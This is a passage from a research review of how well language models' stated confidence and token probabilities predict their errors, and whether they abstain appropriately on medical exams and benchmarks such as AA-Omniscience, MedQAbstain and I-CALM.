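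Calibration also improved with accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy was over 40 points for Phi-3-Mini and under 10 for GPT-4o. For stated confidence, this improvement was almost entirely due to higher accuracy. Phi-3-Mini's Brier score was 0.42 and GPT-4o's was 0.10, and a constant confidence of 100% would have given them 0.44 and 0.11. A patient using GPT-4o sees only what the model writes, which contains far less information about its errors than the token probabilities do.

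The researchers think that a model puts nearly all its probability on one option when it has learned the answer, and spreads it over several when it hasn't. If so, its probabilities should separate right answers from wrong ones better in subjects it has learned well. On questions from mainland China's medical exam, the AUROC for token probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suspect that these small models were trained on little Chinese text.

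*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found the same pattern across tasks. Models estimated the probability of an outcome for the cases in 31 datasets, and confidence was measured as the estimate's distance from 50%. On tasks where a model predicted outcomes well, its confidence also better distinguished its right predictions from its wrong ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because confidence can hardly distinguish them when the estimates contain no information about the outcome. Still, a good score in one subject is weak evidence that a model's confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones in a subject it knows less well.

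The third medical study compares two models with nearly equal scores. In August 2025, Jaworski, Dolata and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the 120 questions of the Polish specialty exam in gastroenterology (*Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o*, 2026). GPT-4o got 102 right (85.0%) and GPT-5 got 104 (86.7%). Both models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10.

| Rating | GPT-4o, right | GPT-4o, wrong | GPT-5, right | GPT-5, wrong |
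|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52 | 7 | 58 | 5 |
| 9 | 45 | 8 | 39 | 5 |
| 8 or lower | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o's average rating was 9.46 for right answers and 9.22 for wrong ones. GPT-5's averages were 9.48 and 8.88. The individual ratings give an AUROC of about 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for GPT-5. Withholding every answer rated 8 or lower would reduce GPT-5's error rate from 13.3% to 9.3%, but would also remove seven right answers. GPT-4o's error rate would fall only from 15.0% to 13.4%.

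Jaworski and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's confidence matches its correctness better than GPT-4o's does, even though the two models are about equally accurate. This would suggest that abstention could improve without a higher exam score, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.28 for GPT-5 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.42) and 0.14 for GPT-4o (−0.05 to 0.31), and the intervals overlap a lot. GPT-5 also ran with its "Thinking" feature on, which GPT-4o lacked, so the extra reasoning may explain the difference.

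One model's results can also vary a lot between exams. The AUROC of GPT-4o's stated confidence was 0.70 on the USMLE questions, 0.59 on the Polish gastroenterology exam and close to chance on the Polish vascular surgery exam. This range is about as wide as the range across all nine models in the USMLE study. The three studies used different rating scales and two languages, so it is hard to say how much of the variation comes from the subject matter.

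### AA-Omniscience

The medical studies made the models answer every question, so they could only test whether a model's confidence would be a good basis for abstaining. AA-Omniscience, the Artificial Analysis test that takes away a point for each error, lets a model decline to answer. The launch version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The model being tested cannot search the web and is told that admitting it doesn't know is better than getting the answer wrong.

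A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c of the n responses are correct and i are incorrect, then

net score = 100 · (c − i)/n

hallucination rate = i/(n − c)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. It is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is the hallucination rate multiplied by one minus the accuracy. At a rate of 25%, a model with 60% accuracy is wrong on 25% × 40% = 10% of all questions, while a model with 20% accuracy is wrong on 25% × 80% = 20%.

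The hallucination rate also falls when a model abstains at random. Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 100%, because every response that was not correct was a wrong answer rather than an abstention. If it skips a random half of the questions, it gets about 30 right and 20 wrong, and its rate drops to 20/70, or 29%, although it has shown no ability to recognise its errors. Its net score, the number right minus the number wrong, falls from 20 to 10.

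The next table has four models from the November 2025 launch and two from the current version. The second and last columns, and the net scores of three launch models, are calculated from the published accuracies, rates and net scores. The last column excludes partly correct answers.

| | Right, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, share of answers given |
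|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Launch version* | | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 | 58% |
| *Version 1.1* | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 7% |

At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score because it declined more of the questions it could not answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, but its answers were no more trustworthy than GPT-5's, since more than half of each model's answers were wrong. Haiku made fewer errors mainly because it answered far fewer questions.

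Jackson and colleagues also compared net scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten other tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. They found that high general intelligence did not reliably predict strong factual knowledge or a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but had high hallucination rates and poor net scores. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, had the opposite profile. Among models with published sizes, larger models were more accurate but did not have consistently lower hallucination rates.

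A change in the index would affect this comparison if it were repeated today. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%. The index would therefore correlate somewhat with AA-Omniscience even if its other tests did not.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions from the original that models had come to answer too easily, so most models score lower on the new version. A different model leads on each measure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54. Argon's net score is outside the top three, so its accuracy must be below 50%.

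Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon scores higher overall if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

The most accurate models make fewer errors than those of a year ago. GPT-5 was wrong on 49% of the launch questions, and Fable 5.1 is wrong on 22% of a harder set. Most of that improvement comes from answering more questions correctly. When Fable doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5. At GPT-5's rate, Fable would still be wrong on only 26% of questions.

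A model can also get a very low hallucination rate while knowing very little. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. A model that small can't know many answers to expert questions, so it must have declined nearly all of them. Declining everything would give a rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which would have ranked fourth of the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. None of the 36 models came close to declining everything, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

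### The ranking on the Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu and colleagues ranked 12 models by BAS on MedQA, SimpleQA and AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Each model gave its answer and confidence together. The table lists the models by MedQA accuracy. The baseline column shows the BAS each model would get on MedQA if it stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

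| | MedQA accuracy | MedQA BAS | MedQA baseline | SimpleQA BAS | AIME BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 0.76 | 0.72 | −0.48 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.8% | 0.76 | 0.71 | −0.63 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 | −1.30 | −5.06 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.0% | 0.74 | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.57 |
| Grok-3 | 91.0% | 0.73 | 0.69 | −0.90 | 0.21 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 86.9% | 0.68 | 0.60 | −0.86 | 0.48 |
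| Mistral (medium) | 84.8% | 0.57 | 0.56 | −1.26 | −1.42 |
| Llama 3.3 | 84.0% | 0.57 | 0.55 | −2.97 | −3.81 |
| Phi-4 | 80.8% | 0.39 | 0.49 | −3.63 | −6.52 |
| Mistral (small) | 80.0% | 0.47 | 0.48 | −1.63 | −1.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.8% | 0.48 | 0.47 | −3.86 | −5.01 |
| Mistral (large) | 75.3% | 0.51 | 0.41 | −1.09 | −0.31 |

DeepSeek's two models tie for first place on MedQA. DeepSeek-R1 is also first on SimpleQA, and gpt-oss-120b is first on AIME. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger and more accurate models generally have more reliable confidence, with substantial variation. The rank correlation between accuracy and BAS is 0.90 on MedQA, 0.86 on AIME and 0.53 on SimpleQA.

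These correlations overstate the relationship because higher accuracy raises BAS by itself. On MedQA, the baseline ranges from 0.41 to 0.72, and most models score within 0.05 of their own baseline. GPT-4o would have scored the same by stating 91.3% every time. Subtracting each model's baseline from its BAS reduces the correlation with accuracy from 0.90 to about 0.2. Much of that drop is due to Mistral's large model, which has the lowest accuracy and the biggest gain over its baseline. Without it, the correlation is about 0.6. There may well be a real relationship, but its apparent strength depends largely on one model.

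*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) reports a similar problem with calibration error. Across most of the models tested, the error fell as accuracy rose, apparently for the same reason. The models' confidence was still useful for deciding when to abstain. With one of the paper's confidence measures, Google's Gemma 7B could raise its accuracy by about 15 percentage points by rejecting less than 30% of the questions.

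Comparing accuracy on one test with BAS on another avoids this arithmetic. MedQA accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.73 with BAS on SimpleQA, higher than the 0.53 for SimpleQA accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b answered few SimpleQA questions correctly but were less overconfident than most of the other models. This is some of the best evidence that a medical exam score can predict how useful a model's confidence is on other tests.

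All 12 models have a negative BAS on SimpleQA, which is worse than never answering. This includes DeepSeek-R1, which has the highest exam score and the least negative BAS, so these results don't show that a high exam score makes a model safe to rely on.

### Problems with comparing models

The 12 models come from six developers, and models from one developer often share training data and methods, so the 12 results are not independent. Averaging the results within each developer lowers the correlation between MedQA accuracy and BAS on SimpleQA only from 0.73 to 0.66. But with six developers, a correlation that high would arise by chance about 9% of the time, compared with less than 1% for 0.73 among 12 unrelated models.

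Related models can make similar mistakes. On the gastroenterology exam, GPT-4o and GPT-5 got the same 15 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 12 of them. The exam board later withdrew two of the 15 because of doubts about their clarity. On AA-Omniscience, a model's developer seemed to matter more than its knowledge. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), notes that Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates. These models included Claude 4.1 Opus, one of the more accurate models tested, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of the least accurate.

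*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) has 46 results for stated confidence, each for a different combination of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format. Because they come from only eight models, the analysis treats results from the same model as related. Where stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, it also better predicted when the model would abstain.

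Stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. A model can therefore act consistently on its confidence and still abstain on questions it would have got right. More accurate confidence should help a model abstain well, but these results suggest that testers need to check directly whether it abstains on the questions it would get wrong.

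Exam scores are also too close together at the top to distinguish the best-scoring models. Five models in Wu and colleagues' ranking scored between 91.0% and 92.1% on MedQA, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points each. But their BAS on SimpleQA ranges from −0.48 to −1.30, a much wider range than chance would explain.

The gap is even larger on AIME. GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models with almost the same MedQA score, but gpt-oss-120b solved 75% of the AIME problems and had a positive BAS. GPT-4o solved 12%, and its BAS of −5.06 is about what it would have got by stating 99.9% confidence in every answer. A hospital comparing only their medical exam scores would not have seen this difference.

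The correlation can also change with the prompt. The table shows the five models that Wu and colleagues also asked for three candidate answers.

| | MedQA accuracy | SimpleQA BAS, one answer | SimpleQA BAS, three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.0% | −0.66 | −0.22 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 86.9% | −0.86 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 | 84.0% | −2.97 | −0.25 |
| Phi-4 | 80.8% | −3.63 | −0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.8% | −3.86 | −0.42 |

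With the original prompt, the models rank in the same order by BAS as by exam score, for a rank correlation of 1. With the three-candidate prompt, the correlation falls to 0.5. Grok-3 Mini drops from second to fourth, and GPT-4o mini rises from last to third. The new prompt also narrows the gap between the best and worst models from 3.2 points to about 0.4. For most of these models, changing the prompt improved BAS by more than switching to the best model in the new ranking would.

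Question format can also affect abstention. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) compared how often models abstained with how much their accuracy changed, for 18 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was −0.99, meaning that accuracy fell more where models abstained more. This correlation came entirely from the six combinations with true-or-false questions. In the 12 with multiple-choice questions, the models almost never abstained, and the correlation was −0.23 and not statistically significant. A study that pools different formats could therefore find a strong relationship that doesn't hold for the multiple-choice questions that licensing exams use.

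No published study seems to relate licensing-exam scores to the quality of abstention across many models. Wu and colleagues come closest, but they had models state their confidence and then calculated what abstaining would have achieved. AA-Omniscience lets models decline, but it is not a licensing exam. Tests built around abstention, such as AbstentionBench and AgentAbstain, are closer to deployed use than to exams. A direct study would give models from many developers both a licensing exam and a separate set of questions they were free to decline, using several prompts for each. It would also need to find out how the models would have answered the questions they declined.

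## Whether models abstain when an exam allows it

Most of the models compared so far had to answer every question, and researchers worked out afterwards what abstaining would have achieved. A model that decides for itself whether to abstain needs more than a useful confidence estimate. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and abstaining scores zero, the break-even probability is 75%, so a model that is 60% sure should abstain. To do so, it has to work out the threshold from the points, compare its confidence with that threshold, and then decline to answer in a setting that looks like an exam. It can fail at any of these steps even if its 60% confidence is accurate.

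### Questions with no right option

One way to test this is to replace the right option with "None of the other answers", as Bedi and colleagues (2025) did with questions from MedQA. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a larger test of the same kind, reports that models' performance fell by up to 38% in Bedi and colleagues' test.

Guo and colleagues tested 15 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, as well as GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and the difficult real cases in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*'s Clinical Challenges. The researchers first measured how often each model picked the right option from among one, two or three wrong ones. Then they replaced the right option with "None of the Above" and told the models to choose it after ruling out the others.

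Every model was worse at rejecting the wrong options than at finding the right one, on all three sets of questions. On the journal cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time and GPT-4o 30% of the time. Several models did worse than the 25% expected from random guessing, including all four sizes of Gemma 3 and the largest Qwen 2.5.

The wording of the option greatly affected how often models chose it. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" only 25% of the time when that option replaced "None of the Above" on the same cases, and it chose "I need assistance" 20% of the time. For most of the other models, the three options ranked in the same order by how often they were chosen.

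Guo and colleagues call the gap between a model's accuracy and its abstention rate the "humility deficit", and find that it generally widens as models get larger. The deficit can widen even when both measures improve. A small model that guesses at random scores 25% on both, so its deficit is zero. A larger model that finds the right option 80% of the time and rejects the wrong ones 50% of the time has a deficit of 30 points. A widening deficit means that abstention improves more slowly than accuracy, or not at all, and the abstention rates are needed to tell which.

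Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average abstention rate by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the journal cases. It hardly changed average accuracy on the first two and lowered it by 2.0 points on the journal cases. Reasoning might increase abstention because a model that checks each option in turn has more chances to detect that none of them fits.

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, removed the right option from standard medical questions and added one that reads "I abstain". Their benchmark, MedQAbstain, presents this as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences, varies how difficult the wrong options are, and asks models for their confidence. State-of-the-art models rarely abstained in any of the settings, even when given only the options without the question.

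GPT-5.5 did better than most of these models on MetaMedQA, the test from the first section (Griot et al., 2025). Its overall accuracy was 84.9%, but it missed about a third of the cases in which the right option was absent. A hospital that knew only the overall accuracy would probably expect fewer misses in these cases.

### Whether removing the right answer is a fair test

"None of the Above" is an answer, because it claims that all the other options are wrong. A model that chooses it correctly has shown medical knowledge and has not really abstained. "I don't know" would be an odd choice for a doctor who recognises the disease and sees that it isn't listed, because that doctor does know the answer. This mismatch could partly explain GPT-5.2's fall from about 50% to 25%, although a wrong diagnosis is a worse choice than either of these options.

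Exam questions also nearly always have a right option, so a model has good reason to expect one. Suppose it believes that one question in 100 lacks a right option. Suppose also that no option looks right to it on 90% of those questions, and on 10% of normal ones because of gaps in its knowledge. When no option looks right, the probability that the right one is missing is then

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%

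When no option looks right, the model's own lack of knowledge is usually a more likely explanation than a faulty question. If half of the questions lacked a right option, the probability that the question was faulty would be 90%. A low abstention rate on altered questions may therefore reflect a low estimate of how often questions are faulty, as well as a tendency not to abstain.

A model that doesn't know the answer still has a reason to choose "I abstain" if errors have serious consequences. It can abstain on MedQAbstain without knowing why no option looks right, which makes MedQAbstain fairer than a test with "None of the Above". Hiding the question makes the test fairer still, because a model that sees only a list of diagnoses has no basis for choosing one and needs no medical knowledge to realise this. If it doesn't abstain, the reason can't be that it overestimates how much medicine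 it knows.

However, these tests can't detect excessive caution. If the right option is always missing, a model that abstains on every question gets a perfect score. A fair test would also include ordinary questions and measure what the model would have answered on those it declined.

### Questions with a missing fact

Doctors more often face missing information than a missing option. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of missing information with about 1,000 questions each from MedQA and the AMBOSS question bank. They used four versions of each question: the original, the original with an option to abstain, one with a key fact removed, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1-mini chose the fact most needed to find the answer and rewrote the question without it.

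The table shows results for six open models on AMBOSS, without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The first three columns cover questions with all their facts.

| | Right, no abstain option | Right, with abstain option | Abstained | Abstained, fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 55.0% | 55.3% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.7% | 55.1% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.9% | 48.0% | 14.3% | 21.1% |
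| Qwen3-8B | 49.6% | 45.3% | 7.6% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.4% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.7% | 14.3% | 36.6% | 36.0% |

Accuracy was a poor predictor of how often a model abstained. Across the 18 open models tested this way, the rank correlation between accuracy on the original questions and abstention when a fact was missing was about −0.2. A model's developer was a much better predictor. All ten Qwen models abstained on at least 10% of the questions with a missing fact, and none of the other eight models reached 4%.

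These rates don't show whether the models abstained on the questions they would have answered wrongly. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompts that encourage abstention, measures this with a score. It takes the share of a model's wrong answers that the model withholds and subtracts the share of its correct answers that it withholds. Perfect abstention scores 100 points, and abstaining at random scores zero.

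Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-0.6B abstained almost equally often on the complete questions. If the answers they still gave were the same as before, Qwen2.5-7B withheld 47% of its errors and 25% of its right answers, a difference of 22 percentage points. Qwen3-0.6B withheld 37% of its errors and 34% of its right answers, a difference of 3 points, so its abstentions were close to random.

Machcha and colleagues report abstention rates of zero for all four GPT models. These zeros may not be measured rates, because the tables also give the GPT models a zero for versions of the questions that had no abstain option, where the other models have a blank. However, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 74.4% when the option was added, which suggests that it rarely abstained on questions it could answer.

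The prompt pushed models to answer by telling them that exactly one option was correct and asking them to make their best effort to select it. Even when a fact was missing, GPT-4.1 got 60% of the questions right, so it should have answered most of them unless an error was considerably worse than an abstention.

People also reviewed a sample of 49 questions with a missing fact that Qwen models had answered with the abstain option available. They judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of them. The models abstained on seven, and the reviewers agreed with five of those. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily but often fail to abstain when they should. The sample supports the second conclusion well, since the models abstained on only five of the 38 questions where they should have. It doesn't support the first, because abstaining was appropriate on 78%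 of the questions, and a model that abstained on seven at random would also have been right about five times.

The study also measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible options. A larger set means more uncertainty. The researchers set aside 30% of the questions and, for each one, calculated one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. They found the cutoff q such that 90% of these values are at or below it. For a new question, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.95, for example, the set includes every option with a probability of 5% or more. The sets should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time if the new questions resemble the ones set aside.

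Adding an abstain option enlarged these sets much more than removing a fact did, and Machcha and colleagues conclude that the option makes models more uncertain. But part of the increase is just the abstain option itself. When it was added, Phi-4's average set grew from 3.31 options to 4.24, and GPT-4o mini's, with step-by-step reasoning, grew from 5.71 to 6.71. Removing a fact doesn't add an option to the question, so comparing the two effects directly is misleading.

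Machcha and colleagues put four worked examples before each question with a missing fact. Abstaining was right in about a quarter of the pool the examples came from. With the examples, 12 of the 18 models abstained more often and six abstained less often. Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose from 11% to 29%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 45% to 24%.

They also report that Qwen's "thinking" mode makes abstention slightly less likely. But most of the published AMBOSS figures for this mode equal the average of the same model's results with and without worked examples. These figures probably don't measure thinking, so they are not good evidence against the benefit Guo and colleagues found from reasoning.

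### How the question format affects abstention

A model may also choose an abstain option because of the question's format. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* added an "Unknown" option to true-or-false logic problems and to four-option questions. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 500 questions from each of six collections. On the true-or-false problems, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On the four-option questions, they chose it at most 7.4% of the time, and on MedQA 0.6% to 2.5% of the time.

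Difficulty doesn't explain this difference. Without an "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano got about half of the questions wrong on LogiQA, a four-option reasoning test. When it could choose "Unknown", it did so on 5.6% of them. On FOLIO, one of the true-or-false collections, it got 16% wrong without the option but chose "Unknown" on 22% with it. If these choices reflected its chance of being right, it would have abstained more often on LogiQA than on FOLIO.

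The letters on the options don't explain the results either. Relabelling the true-or-false problems with A for true, B for false and C for "Unknown" barely changed them for most models. When random words such as "Triangular" and "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown", the models chose those words almost as often. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

The paper argues that the extra option itself triggers abstention and that models imitate its surface pattern. Its main evidence comes from a retest, without the option, on the questions the models had abstained on. They got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing, which the paper treats as proof that they could answer. But the models got about 79% of all the true-or-false problems right without the option, so the ones they had abstained on were harder than average. If a right answer earns one point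 and a wrong one loses three, abstaining on questions with a 66% chance of success would be correct. The remark about "Cerulean" is also consistent with a model using whatever means it had to express doubt.

Models that chose "Unknown" may not have been abstaining. Both true-or-false collections also contain problems, left out of this part of the study, whose official answer is "Unknown" because the given statements don't settle the question. A model that chose it could therefore have been giving a wrong answer about the logic. When the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, at least 94.6% of the explanations were that the problem was unanswerable, not that the model couldn't solve it.

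The results for medical questions are easier to interpret. All three models made some errors on MedQA, and an option to decline without penalty prevented few of them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell by 2.9 points when the option was added, but it declined only 1.0% of the time, so it must have answered more questions wrong. Guo and colleagues also report that including "I don't know" among the options can increase wrong answers.

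### Whether models respond to penalties

An option to abstain may have little effect if the model doesn't know how bad an error would be. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would get one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining, and a penalty for a wrong answer. The penalty ranged up to 100 points. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models also stated their confidence in each answer.

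A model that acts on its own confidence should answer nearly everything when the penalty is small. At a penalty of 10 it should answer only when it is at least 91% confident, and at 100 only when at least 99% confident. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence stayed the same, as it should, because a penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is right.

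Wang and colleagues divide scores by one plus the penalty so that results at different penalties are comparable. If a model with accuracy a answers every question at a penalty of L, its score is then

(a − L(1 − a)) / (1 + L) = a − L/(1 + L)

This score is the model's accuracy minus the break-even probability. At a penalty of 10, it is negative on any test where the model gets fewer than 91% of questions right.

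The researchers then calculated the scores models would have received if software had decided for them whether to answer, by comparing their stated confidence with the threshold. The table gives average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 and above.

| | Average stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
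| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.85 | −0.17 |

The software improved every model's score, and Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models have useful confidence but don't act on it. The figures are weak support for that, because all ten models still scored below zero and would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Scores ranged from just below zero for GPT-5-nano to −0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5-nano scored highest largely because its stated confidence was so low that the software rarely let it answer.

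The results on GPQA are better evidence. Averaged over all penalties, nine of the ten models scored above zero when they decided for themselves whether to answer, and all ten scored higher when software decided. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 0.25 to 0.32. Even here, any rule that made models answer less often as the penalty rose would produce part of the gain.

The basic prompt may have discouraged abstention, because it asked for the model's "best answer" straight after explaining the scores. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that told models to abstain if they were not confident enough, but it made almost no difference. So the failure doesn't seem to come from the models not realising that they could abstain.

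This is harder to reconcile with the open-rubric experiment by Kalai and colleagues, in which all four models scored higher at a penalty of 1 when the prompt stated the scoring rule. Perhaps models respond to being told that errors are penalized but barely respond to the size of the penalty. Moon's finding that permission to abstain mattered far more than the stated threshold is consistent with this explanation.

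### Stated confidence and the decision to abstain

The models Wang and colleagues tested may have had information about whether to commit to an answer but not used it because the prompt looked like a test. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* separated answering from deciding whether to abstain. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that it could later abstain. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or respond "I don't know". The main experiment tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B on multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder variant of MMLU.

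These models abstained at rates from 6% to 83%. In every case they withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, but by only 3 to 22 percentage points, so abstaining was a somewhat informative but far from reliable sign that an answer would have been wrong.

Stated confidence predicted these decisions better than it predicted whether the answers were right. Token probability predicted both almost equally well. It also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number.

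Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it were only the model's estimate of being right. If a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below some level, that confidence will predict its decisions perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. To test this explanation, the study removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention but was close to chance at predicting correctness. Stated confidence therefore seems to contain something besides an estimate of being right, which the paper describes as readiness to commit to an answer.

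The paper also found that the two Gemma models' internal activity just after answering, before the prompt mentioned abstaining, predicted whether they would later abstain. In Gemma 4, shifting this activity along a pattern linked to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained. As with the abstention patterns in the first section, this doesn't show that the model would abstain on the questions it is likely to get wrong.

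Token probability, where the model's developer makes it available, looks like a better signal than stated confidence for system builders deciding which of a model's answers to withhold. Stated confidence is more useful for predicting what the model itself will do.

### Better prompts

Wang and colleagues found that instructing models to use confidence changed little, but Zong and colleagues had more success with a fuller prompt called I-CALM. They ask the model for a confidence level, tell it the points for each outcome, and give it five short principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If p is the probability that its answer is right, the model should then answer when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7.

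The researchers tested I-CALM on PopQA, which asks about little-known facts. Whenever a model abstained, they asked again and made it guess, to measure the answers its abstentions had prevented. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini. The last column gives each method's score per 100 questions under I-CALM's point system.

| | Answered | Wrong, share of answers | Errors withheld | Right answers withheld | Score |
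|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 97% | 53% | 5% | 1% | about −5 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29% | 22% | 88% | 53% | 45 |
| Software threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 18% | 37 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% | 34 |
| Abstaining on everything | 0% | – | 100% | 100% | 40 |

With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld wrong answers 44 percentage points more often than right ones, compared with 34 points when it was simply told to admit when it was unsure. Zong and colleagues consider the simpler instruction too cautious because it made the model withhold more than half of its right answers. But under I-CALM's own scoring, the simpler instruction did best, and I-CALM did worse than abstaining on every question. About 64% of the answers the model gave with I-CALM were right, and it needed 70% to break even.

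The software threshold, set to answer the same number of questions as I-CALM, also did slightly better than I-CALM for this model, but I-CALM did better on the other two. Averaged over all three models, I-CALM's advantage in withholding errors rather than right answers was 28.7% larger than that of the best alternative that answered the same number of questions. A simpler prompt risks making a model abstain too much. When Llama 3 8B, one of the other two models, was told that it could say "I don't know", it answered only 0.2% of the questions.

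Zong and colleagues found that, of the prompt's three parts, the points for abstaining had the largest effect. Without the request for confidence, the models abstained on nearly everything, and the principles helped them abstain when they were likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for errors and found that the models' behavior barely changed. A reward for abstaining can create the same incentive as a penalty for errors, but models may react to it differently, perhaps because it makes "I don't know" a success. The two studies used different models, questions and instructions, so testing this would require giving the same model both versions.

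## Confidence on harder questions, and whether a threshold carries over

A hospital that sets a confidence threshold using exam questions assumes that answers given with 90% confidence will be correct just as often on its own questions. This assumption is often wrong when the new questions are harder, because models, like people, tend to lower their confidence by less than their accuracy falls.

### What makes a question hard

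Exam boards usually measure a question's difficulty by the share of people who get it wrong. Item response theory, a statistical method that many of them use, estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every candidate together. In its simplest form, a candidate of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

The probability of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises with ability. The method lets exam boards compare candidates who answered different questions, but it assumes that the questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone.

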